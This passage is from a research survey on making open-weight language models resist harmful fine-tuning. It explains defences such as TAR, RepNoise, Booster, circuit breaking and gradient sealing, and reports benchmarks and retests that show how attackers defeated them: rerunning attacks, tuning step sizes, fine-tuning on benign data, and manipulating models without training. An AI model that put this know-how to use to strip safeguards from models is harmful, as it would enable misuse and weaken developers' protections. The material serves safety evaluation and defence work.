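Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, give such a definition. Let $F(\theta)$ be how well a model with weights $\theta$ performs in a forbidden domain, and $R(\theta)$ how well it performs on normal tasks. An attack $A$ turns the released weights $\theta_{\text{rel}}$ into new ones. It succeeds if the result is both harmful and still useful:

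$$\mathbb E[F(A(\theta_{\text{rel}}))]>\epsilon_f \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb E[R(A(\theta_{\text{rel}}))]>\epsilon_u$$

The thresholds $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_u$ are the most forbidden capability the defender will accept and the least usefulness the attacker needs. The defence works if no attack in a chosen class $\mathfrak A$ succeeds and the release itself costs little ordinary performance, compared with the original weights $\theta_o$:

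$$R(\theta_{\text{rel}})\ge R(\theta_o)-\epsilon_r$$

The choice of $\mathfrak A$ includes a limit on the attacker's computation. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights but will not use a significant fraction of the computation that pretraining took, because anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards. They give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit.

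*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) adds two requirements. The defence should hold against harmful examples that the developer did not use to prepare it, and the model should remain about as easy to fine-tune on harmless data as it was before. A defence that blocked all fine-tuning would remove one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

No test can cover every attack in a large class. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare the problem to the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and promises nothing about other tools or longer attempts. They want developers to limit claims about models in the same way. (Qi also led the earlier study that found safety tuning concentrated in the first few tokens.)

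### When a company runs the fine-tuning

An attacker who has a company fine-tune its closed model can mix harmful examples into an otherwise ordinary dataset, but controls nothing else. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write the uploaded data as a mixture of benign data $\mathcal D_B$ and harmful data $\mathcal D_H$, where the company doesn't know the harmful fraction $p$:

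$$\mathcal D_{\text{user}}=(1-p)\,\mathcal D_B+p\,\mathcal D_H$$

A company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data can inspect the data, refuse the job, or test the finished model before the customer uses it. But filters miss disguised examples, and privacy rules or contracts may forbid a full search. Two defences, Vaccine and Booster, therefore strengthen the model against harmful fine-tuning before the customer's job begins, without inspecting the customer's data.

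Vaccine makes the model's internal representations less sensitive to disturbance. During safety tuning, it takes the output $h_l$ of each attention module (a part of the network that combines information from different positions in the text) and shifts it in the direction that raises the safety loss $\mathcal L$ fastest:

$$\tilde h_l=h_l+\rho\,\frac{g_l}{\lVert g_l\rVert},\qquad g_l=\nabla_{h_l}\mathcal L$$

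The model then has to learn to refuse despite a worst-case shift of size $\rho$ in its representations. Harmful fine-tuning tends to move these representations, so a model that still refuses after a small shift should lose its refusals less easily.

Booster works on the weights. It calculates the gradient $g_h$ of the loss on harmful examples, which gives the direction of a harmful training step, and takes one small step that way on a temporary copy. It then calculates the gradient again there, as $\tilde g_h$, and adds the difference to the ordinary safety gradient $g_s$:

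$$g_{\text{final}}=g_s+\lambda\,(g_h-\tilde g_h)$$

The added term steers the model towards weights where a harmful step makes little progress, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

Akram and colleagues combined the two methods and attacked the result by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. The combination produced the least harmful content of the defences they compared, but Booster on its own refused the most test prompts, five out of ten. They ran the test only once per defence, and they present the difference as a pattern that larger tests would have to confirm.

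Success in this setting doesn't carry over to an attacker who holds the weights. When Rosati and colleagues gave the attacker full control, Vaccine reduced the harmfulness score after the weakest of six attacks from 0.47 to 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the other five, the score was between 0.70 and 0.76, about the same as without a defence. Security Vectors, which they also tested, did better against the weaker attacks, but it needs an extra component to stay attached to the model during fine-tuning, and only a company that runs the training can require that.

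### TAR and simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues designed their method, TAR, for an attacker with full control. It borrows from adversarial training, in which a model practises against attacks while it learns:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that scrambles its processing of hazardous text.
2. TAR runs a simulated attack on the current weights, usually 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning.
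3. It measures how harmful the attacked version has become.
4. It adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would do less harm, while keeping performance on harmless text.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with other simulated attacks, 750 times in the experiments on hazardous knowledge.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb E_{A\sim\mathcal A_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

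Here $\mathcal A_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}$ is the harm that remains after an attack, and $\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}$ is the damage to ordinary performance. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between these two losses. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights and applies the gradient measured at the shifted weights to the original weights.

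The choice of $\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. Maximizing the attacker's training loss taught the model to make that loss explode in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens when given hazardous text. This eventually blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

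They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with the WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table shows average accuracy after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. RMU is the unlearning method that Łucki and colleagues largely undid with ten harmless examples.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
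|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

By these averages, TAR was far more durable than RMU, but it lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average. The biosecurity version lost about 30% of its margin over random guessing on subjects it should have kept.

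TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 72.5% of the time against an ordinary safety-tuned Llama 3 and about 64% of the time against the TAR version. The TAR model also scored lower on conversation, at 6.3 compared with 8.1. This fits earlier evidence that propensities are harder to protect than knowledge, although Tamirisa and colleagues also used far fewer rounds of TAR training for refusals.

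### The retest of TAR

Qi and colleagues tested the biosecurity model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. They ran three attacks from the original evaluation five times each, changing only the random element in the training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the accuracy of the unprotected model. The original figures were genuine, since they fell within the range of the new results, but they didn't show how much the results varied between runs.

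An attacker can repeat a failed attack and keep the best result. If a single run succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five independent runs is $1-0.7^5\approx0.83$, or 83%. An average over runs hides this. So does the expected value in Li and colleagues' definition, unless the class of attacks includes running the same attack several times. Averaging over different attacks causes a similar problem. Of the 28 attacks in the version that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 were variations of one approach on the same dataset. A good average over these attacks is weak evidence about the most effective one, which a determined attacker will look for. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that some less resource-intensive forms of fine-tuning overcame the defense.

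Qi and colleagues also found why some attacks had failed. The first few training steps on a TAR model produced extremely large gradients, which probably changed the weights so much that the model broke. When fine-tuning stayed stable at the start, it recovered most of the accuracy every time. TAR therefore seems to have protected the model partly by making fine-tuning unstable, without removing the knowledge. Fine-tuning on harmless material, which TAR is meant to allow, also restored much of the accuracy on hazardous biology.

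Tamirisa and colleagues have scaled back their claims for TAR. In the original abstract, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps, and Qi and colleagues cite a claimed maximum of 5,000. In the abstract of the 2025 published version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim hundreds of steps. Even this claim holds only for attacks like those they tried, because the retest shows that how the attacker uses the steps matters more than how many there are.

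### Scrambling representations

RepNoise, the method of Rosati and colleagues, tries to remove the information a model would use to relearn harmful behaviour. As a model reads a harmful text $X$, it produces internal activations $Z$, and it uses these to predict the next tokens. If $Z$ were random noise, it would contain nothing about the text, and fine-tuning would have little to build on. RepNoise minimises

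$$\mathcal L_{\text{RepNoise}}=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The term $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text. The term $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the prediction loss on harmful text, and its minus sign means that training pushes it up. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise:

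$$\ell_{\text{noise}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z\mid X)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

In practice Rosati and colleagues replace this distance with one that is easier to estimate, and apply it layer by layer.

The method was tested on Llama 2 by fine-tuning the model on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. A classifier then scored the model's answers for harmfulness.

| Defence | Before attack | After the weakest attack | After the strongest attack |
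|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

More safety training gave no protection. The noise term provided nearly all of it, and it had to act deep in the network. When Rosati and colleagues held the earliest layers fixed while installing the defence, a weak attack raised the score to 0.73. RepNoise also resisted training on toxic text. Toxicity after the attacks never exceeded 0.07, compared with up to 0.74 for the undefended model. General ability hardly changed, and the model learned five harmless tasks about as well as before.

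Rosati and colleagues found that more aggressive training or more data could still defeat RepNoise. A defence prepared with one collection of harmful questions could fail against another, and it did not carry over from harmful questions to toxic text. A developer is unlikely to have examples that closely match an attacker's. The researchers also considered protecting models against malicious code, but the models they looked at did not refuse to write it, so there was no safeguard to make durable. A developer with a toxic model would have the same problem with every kind of harm.

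RepNoise was less robust than its designers' main results suggested. Their software ran each attack identically every time. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with some randomness and found that, for the more aggressive ones, the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The defence failed more consistently when they used a standard, widely available training program. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples also restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions, so RepNoise had not removed the harmful information from the model's representations.

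Circuit breaking, which unrelated fine-tuning quickly undid in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, also changes representations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the method mainly as a defence against jailbreaks. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the original ones, while its activations on harmless text stay close to the original. In simplified form, with $h_0$ for the original activations and $h_\theta$ for the new ones, the loss is

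$$\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_{\text{harm}}),h_\theta(x_{\text{harm}}))\big)+c\,\lVert h_0(x_{\text{safe}})-h_\theta(x_{\text{safe}})\rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Once a harmful answer begins, the model's processing should be disrupted, making the answer useless. The same paper also considers a monitor that reads the activations and stops the model when it detects harm. Unlike circuit breaking, this monitor would not be part of the weights.

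Defenders can combine circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which resembles Vaccine. At each step, an inner search looks for the small change $\delta$ to the model's activations that does most to bring out harmful behaviour, and the model then learns to behave safely despite it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L_{\text{safe}}\big(h_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\Big]$$

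This trains the model against a wide range of internal disturbances without simulating a separate attack for each. However, Li and colleagues group it with methods that suppress a known behaviour at release but do not address what later training can do.

Circuit breaking has done poorly in tests by other teams. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to an attack on the numerical form of the input, after which it succeeded every time. The attack requires access to the model's internals, which anyone with an open-weight model has, but it does not involve fine-tuning. After Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time against the version with circuit breaking and 72.5% of the time against the version with only its ordinary safety tuning. For RepNoise, tested on the older Llama 2, the figure was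 74.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their result for circuit breaking agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' finding.

### Making harmful training backfire

SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), allows harmful fine-tuning to proceed but makes it damage the whole model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write its central term as the similarity between two gradients:

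$$\mathcal L_{\text{SD}}=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{harm}},\ \nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{benign}}\big)$$

Minimising this makes the gradients point in opposite directions. If an attacker then takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the harmful loss, the benign loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{benign}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{benign}}$$

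which is positive when the gradients oppose each other. The model therefore gets worse at everything else as it gets better at harm, and under Li and colleagues' definition an attack that leaves the model useless has failed.

A short fine-tuning attack might finish before it seriously damaged the model. SEAM therefore also raises the model's loss on harmful text before release, so that the attacker needs more training steps, which do more damage. A third loss term trains the model to give safe refusals, which keeps it usable.

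The approximation applies to small steps near the released weights. SEAM makes the gradients oppose each other there, but their directions can change as the weights move, so the defense may weaken during a long attack. Kuo and colleagues cite earlier work in which small adjustments to fine-tuning defeated the protection in such models.

The trap also works only if the attacker trains the model. In 2026, Kuo and colleagues and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* both found that an attacker can get models with such safeguards to comply with many harmful requests without any fine-tuning. A defence that only penalises training steps can't prevent this while the weights still contain harmful knowledge from pretraining.

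### Gradient sealing

Li and colleagues study a case that unlearning research usually leaves aside, in which the released model has not yet learned the forbidden material and the developer wants to stop others from teaching it. They took a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, that had never seen certain facts about a set of authors, and applied several unlearning methods to suppress those facts in advance. They then trained it on other facts about the same authors. Low scores at release had not made the model hard to teach. A measure of how much of the new material it could reproduce rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU and from 0.112 to 0.326 with NPO, another unlearning method.

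Their explanation concerns the gradient of the attacker's loss, $g_a$. Let $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$ pick out the part of this gradient that affects forbidden performance, and let $L_{\mathcal F}$ be a constant. Under some simplifying assumptions, one training step of size $\eta$ can improve forbidden performance by at most

$$\Delta S_{\mathcal F}\le\eta\,L_{\mathcal F}\,\lVert\Pi_{\mathcal S}\,g_a\rVert+O(\eta^2)$$

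Unlearning lowers the model's current performance but may leave this gradient large. Gradient sealing tries to shrink it, using a property of the units in the network. Many of them pass a signal on when their input is positive and almost nothing when it is strongly negative. In the negative range, a small change in the input has almost no effect on the output, so hardly any gradient flows back through the unit and training barely changes the weights that feed it. The method works as follows:

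1. The developer fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on sample forbidden material and records which units respond more strongly as it learns.
2. The developer discards the copy and returns to the original weights.
3. Further training pushes the inputs of those units far below zero for forbidden text, while also suppressing forbidden answers and preserving normal performance.

The disposable copy seems to be a useful guide. Units that changed most when the model learned the sample also tended to change most when it later learned different facts, with a rank correlation of 0.617. In another test, the researchers used the sample to identify the most sensitive 10% of units in each layer, then completely blocked learning through them. This reduced the model's gain from training by about 24%, more than blocking the same number of random units did. But most of the gain remained, and blocking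 the units required interfering with the attacker's training. A real defender cannot do that, so the finished method has to get the same effect from the released weights alone.

Li and colleagues report that their method resists later attempts to teach the model forbidden material better than unlearning methods do, both on WMDP and on a test with fictional authors. These results come from the method's designers, and the history of TAR and RepNoise is a good reason to wait for another team's tests.

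### A toy case of slowed learning

Many of these defences aim to make a model learn harmful behaviour slowly. A simple calculation shows why a model that learns slowly in one test may learn faster when an attacker trains it differently.

Suppose that an attacker only has to move one number, $x$, to zero, and that the loss is $\tfrac12cx^2$. The curvature $c$ says how steep the valley is. Each training step subtracts the step size $s$ times the slope $cx$:

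$$x_{t+1}=x_t-s\,c\,x_t=(1-sc)\,x_t$$

After $n$ steps, the remaining distance is $|1-sc|^n$ times the original. With $c=1$ and $s=0.1$, each step leaves 90% of the distance, so cutting it tenfold takes 22 steps ($0.9^{22}\approx0.098$).

| Curvature $c$ | Step size $s$ | Distance left after each step | Steps to cut the distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 99.9% | about 2,300 |
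| 0.01 | 10 | 90% | 22 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 900% | never |
| 100 | 0.001 | 90% | 22 |

If a defender flattens the valley from $c=1$ to $c=0.01$, the attack takes about a hundred times as many steps, provided the attacker keeps the same step size. If the attacker makes the step size a hundred times larger, the attack takes 22 steps again, because the number of steps depends only on the product $sc$. With $s=1/c$, the attacker reaches the bottom in a single step, whatever the curvature. Rosati and colleagues measure resistance by the minimum number of steps an attacker needs, and flattening this valley doesn't increase that number.

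Steepening the valley doesn't help either. At $c=100$, a step size of 0.1 overshoots and the distance grows ninefold with each step, so a test at only that step size would make the model look impossible to fine-tune. A smaller step size brings the number of steps back to 22. This looks similar to what Qi and colleagues found in TAR, where very large early gradients made some attacks fail but more stable training succeeded.

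The inequality behind gradient sealing has the same feature because it includes the step size $\eta$. If the relevant gradient shrinks a hundredfold and the step size grows a hundredfold, the inequality's main term stays the same, although the inequality is only informative for small steps. Researchers call the general approach convergence-rate control, and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) examines its limits.

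The toy example omits much that favours the defender. A real model has billions of weights, and a step large enough for a flat direction may be far too large for a steep one. Suppose the attacker must use one step size for two directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01. Any step size of 2 or more fails in the steep direction, and just below 2 the flat direction still needs about 114 steps, which is many more than 22 but far fewer than 2,300. Common training algorithms reduce this protection by adjusting the step size separately for each weight.

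Large steps can also destroy abilities that the attacker wants to keep, and the toy has no such abilities. In a real network the curvature changes as the weights move, so the attacker has to find workable settings by trial and error. The failed runs take time and money, but usually much less than training a model from scratch.

Most importantly, the toy example assumes that the attacker's data already points to the right answer. This is realistic when the attacker wants compliance, but much less so when the attacker wants hazardous knowledge that the model never had, because changing the step size cannot supply missing facts.

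### What defenders reply

Casper and colleagues share the usual reply that a safeguard only has to make harmful fine-tuning difficult enough to deter attackers. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may make it harder for some attackers. Some attacks on TAR did fail in the retest, and an attacker who doesn't know why an attack failed may give up.

Making harmful fine-tuning harder does less to prevent misuse when one skilled person can still do it and publish the altered model. A defence that takes an expert a week to break would therefore delay misuse by others for about a week, unless the expert kept the result private or hosting sites removed it.

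Durable safeguards may be more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents isn't trying to remove the refusals, and it won't repeat the same job until they disappear. Qi and colleagues regard protection against accidental loss as real progress. The evidence that RepNoise provides it is mixed. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, harmless training on five tasks did not make the model more harmful, but one of the tasks made a later attack more effective, raising the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.08 to 0.27. The 100 harmless examples that weakened RepNoise in the retest came from earlier research on data that undermines safety tuning, so they probably weaken safeguards more than an ordinary firm's data would.

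Defenders can also combine several safeguards. Rosati and colleagues expect RepNoise to supplement other defences, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls for tiered safeguards, with tests before release that cover prompts, internal representations and weights. Applying circuit breaking to a model trained on filtered data is one combination that stays in the weights. Combining safeguards helps most if they fail for different reasons, because a single round of fine-tuning may undo two methods that suppress the same knowledge.

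The third reply is to train against more kinds of attack. Tamirisa and colleagues added new attacks to their tests whenever they found one that broke an intermediate version of TAR, and they report that developers can repair particular weaknesses. Kuo and colleagues trained on a simulated version of one attack that doesn't use fine-tuning, on top of an existing defence. This lowered the success rates of such attacks by 10 to 20%, but some had succeeded more than 90% of the time, so many would still work.

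Fixing a weakness in a defense can also make the model less useful to honest users. An early version of the TAR biosecurity model scored near chance on the standard test, but it scored more than 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it had become too sensitive to harmless questions about biology. Each new attack added to the training carries the same risk, and an attacker still needs only one method that the developer left out.

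## Measuring resistance: attacker budgets, benchmarks and pre-release tests

Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, a claim of resistance needs to include the resources an attacker must use and how useful the model remains after the attack. Most of these resource estimates come from the designers of the defences, and they are generous. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites an observation by Casper and colleagues that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

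### What the attacker spends

Researchers usually measure an attacker's budget in optimisation steps, the number of times training updates the weights. Steps are easy to count but are a poor measure of effort, because one step can process two examples or two thousand. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked models that had unlearned hazardous biology. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods they tested.

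The number of tokens in the attacker's training run is a better measure, and together with the model's size it gives the computing cost. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

$$C\approx 6\,N\,D,\qquad D=n_{\text{steps}}\times b$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of tokens, and $b$ the tokens per step. Suppose a model with 8 billion weights withstands 500 steps of 16,384 tokens each. That is about 8.2 million tokens and $3.9\times10^{17}$ operations, or 65 minutes on a processor that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second. If an attacker needs forty attempts to find settings that work, the total is about 43 hours, which is still within reach of a hobbyist with a rented machine.

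Data and expertise are harder to quantify, and they are a barrier mainly when the model lacks the knowledge an attacker wants. A defence can therefore look strong when measured by one budget and weak by another. If it makes the attack above take ten times as many steps, it adds about ten hours of processor time, which would deter few people. A model that never learned the hazardous material might need fewer steps than that to learn it, but still be harder to misuse because the attacker has to obtain the material first.

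### When the attack ruins the model

Some attacks badly damage the abilities they were meant to unlock. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only to make it comply, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The model agreed to harmful requests but had lost most of the competence that would make its answers dangerous, so counting the attack as a success would overstate the risk.

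They therefore count an attack only if the model's MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than a tenth. MMLU-Pro is a fair stand-in for general usefulness. When its score fell by a tenth or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least that much in 79 to 89% of cases.

The limit on capability loss is still a choice, and allowing a fall of a fifth produced more harmful models, especially among the smaller Qwen3 models. A strict limit is better suited to harms that require a competent model, such as technical help with a weapon. Flooding a forum with slurs doesn't require one, so a strict limit may understate attackers' ability to produce abusive language.

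### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because published results could not be compared when each defence was evaluated with its own attacks and measures. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with a built-in defence, used as their designers had released them.

Each model underwent nine kinds of tampering. Two used harmless fine-tuning to imitate accidental tampering, six used harmful fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal representations while it ran. For each model and attack, an automated search made 40 attempts with different settings and kept the most harmful result within the usefulness limit. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether an answer complies with the request and how specific and convincing it is.

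At least one kind of tampering worked well on each of the 21 models, with worst-case scores all above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Attackers also gain little from knowing the best method, since the most effective kind of tampering averaged 0.84 across the models, while the two plainest kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and 0.81.

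In a smaller trial, larger models were no more resistant to tampering. The same plain attack brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller Qwen3 model. Ordinary post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, had no consistent effect. After tampering, it slightly lowered the scores of Qwen3 models and slightly raised those of Llama models, apparently because the Llama assistants wrote better answers once they complied. Mistral 7B's assistant version had little resistance to begin with, scoring 0.64 before any tampering.

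None of the five built-in defences withstood the attacks. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, made the model safer after harmless fine-tuning (0.26, compared with 0.35 without it) but averaged the same 0.85 as the undefended model under malicious attacks. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the TAR model answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, but most came from wrong answers. The usefulness limit doesn't capture this loss, because it compares a tampered model with the same model just before tampering.

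In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the designers' recommended settings:

- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, about the level of guessing, and average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70.
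- TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Several of these methods were not designed for an attacker with full control, so the team also tried a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and with only 2% harmful examples in the data. Tuning Booster against this attack lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration of Booster and TAR in this test scored at least 0.82. Booster may therefore be useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers and can limit both the length of the job and the share of harmful examples, but it gives almost no protection when the attacker sets those limits.

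TamperBench's published results cover only safeguards that make a model refuse. They do not test models that lack hazardous knowledge in the first place.

### TamperTest

A score taken at the end of an attack can't distinguish a safeguard that failed at step 50 from one that failed at step 450. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack instead. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two at each point and add up the products over the run:

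$$\mathrm{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{safety}(t)\times\text{capability}(t)\,dt$$

They call the result the tamper resistance integral. Their published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to have divided the integral by the length of the run. The example below does the same.

Suppose that a defended model has a capability of 0.6 throughout. At first it can only guess at four-option biology questions, which gives a safety of 0.75 and a product of 0.45. Once the safeguard fails, it answers 60% of them correctly, so safety is 0.4 and the product is 0.24. If it fails between steps 400 and 500, the product stays at 0.45 for four intervals and averages 0.345 over the fifth:

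$$\frac{4\times0.45+0.345}{5}=0.429$$

If it fails between steps 0 and 100, the score is $(0.345+4\times0.24)/5=0.261$. The table also includes a model that never had a safeguard and one whose safeguard ruined it, leaving it with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.15.

| Model | Step 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard fails late | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.429 |
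| Safeguard fails early | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.261 |
| No safeguard | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| Ruined by its safeguard | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

The measure separates the first two models, which would score the same on a test at step 500, and ranks the ruined model last. But the model with no safeguard still scores 0.24, so a higher score can mean either that a model resists tampering or that it had little knowledge of hazardous biology relative to its general ability. This makes comparisons between model families hard to interpret.

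The highest of Dahlgren and Muhamed's eleven scores, 0.358, went to Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence. They suggest that its carefully chosen training data may explain this. Among the larger Llama models, the version with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, an undefended one 0.316 and the one with circuit breaking 0.297. The 0.005 gap between the first two is too small to mean much, because changing the number of examples processed per step moved one model's score by 0.022 and each test had only 100 questions. The undefended model was also a newer release (Llama 3.1) than the defended ones (Llama 3).

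TAR came last with 0.145. Averaged over the run, its safety was 0.917 and its capability 0.144. Guessing would give a safety of about 0.75, so TAR did worse than guessing on hazardous questions as well as harmless ones, probably because it was failing to give valid answers. This agrees with TamperBench's finding that TAR's resistance comes with a large loss of ordinary ability.

TamperBench searches for the attacker's best settings, while TamperTest uses fixed attacks. A model could score well against fixed attacks and fail against better-chosen ones, as TAR did. One attack by Tamirisa and colleagues made no progress after about 200 of its 1,000 steps, but other attacks succeeded in the retest.

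### What tests with prompts miss

Most safety tests send prompts to a finished model and look at the answers. To find out how much these tests miss, Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods, with several versions of each, to make 65 models from Llama 3 8B that were meant to have lost their knowledge of hazardous biology. They then attacked every model in eleven ways, five that changed only the input and six that tampered with the weights or internal activations. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions for the best version of some of the methods.

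| Method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

In the clearest case, circuit breaking, tampering restored nearly all the lost knowledge, whereas the best of five prompt attacks raised accuracy by only two points. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, yet they recovered more than 30 points for every method that preserved the model's usefulness. As before, TAR resisted well but left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

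Tampering tests also help assess models that stay on a company's servers. A tester can't try every prompt, so the worst answer found may not be the worst possible. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also matched or beat private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered jailbreak might achieve. However, all of these models derive from one original, and others may behave differently.

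Developers have not always tested models for resistance to tampering before releasing the weights. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 include no tampering tests.

### Tampering without training

Budgets measured in training steps assume that the attacker trains the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open-weight models against attackers who do no training and manipulate only the model's input or internal representations. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary recent model; SafeLM, which had learned safe behaviour during pretraining; and a small Llama with a self-destructive safeguard. The attacks substantially increased harmful responses.

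*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that attack success rates against defended models rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, with very little computing. The range is wide, so some defences kept part of their value. But a safeguard that withstands thousands of training steps has a real resistance of zero steps if one of these lower-compute attacks works, and a benchmark that tests only fine-tuning would miss this.

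### The gpt-oss test

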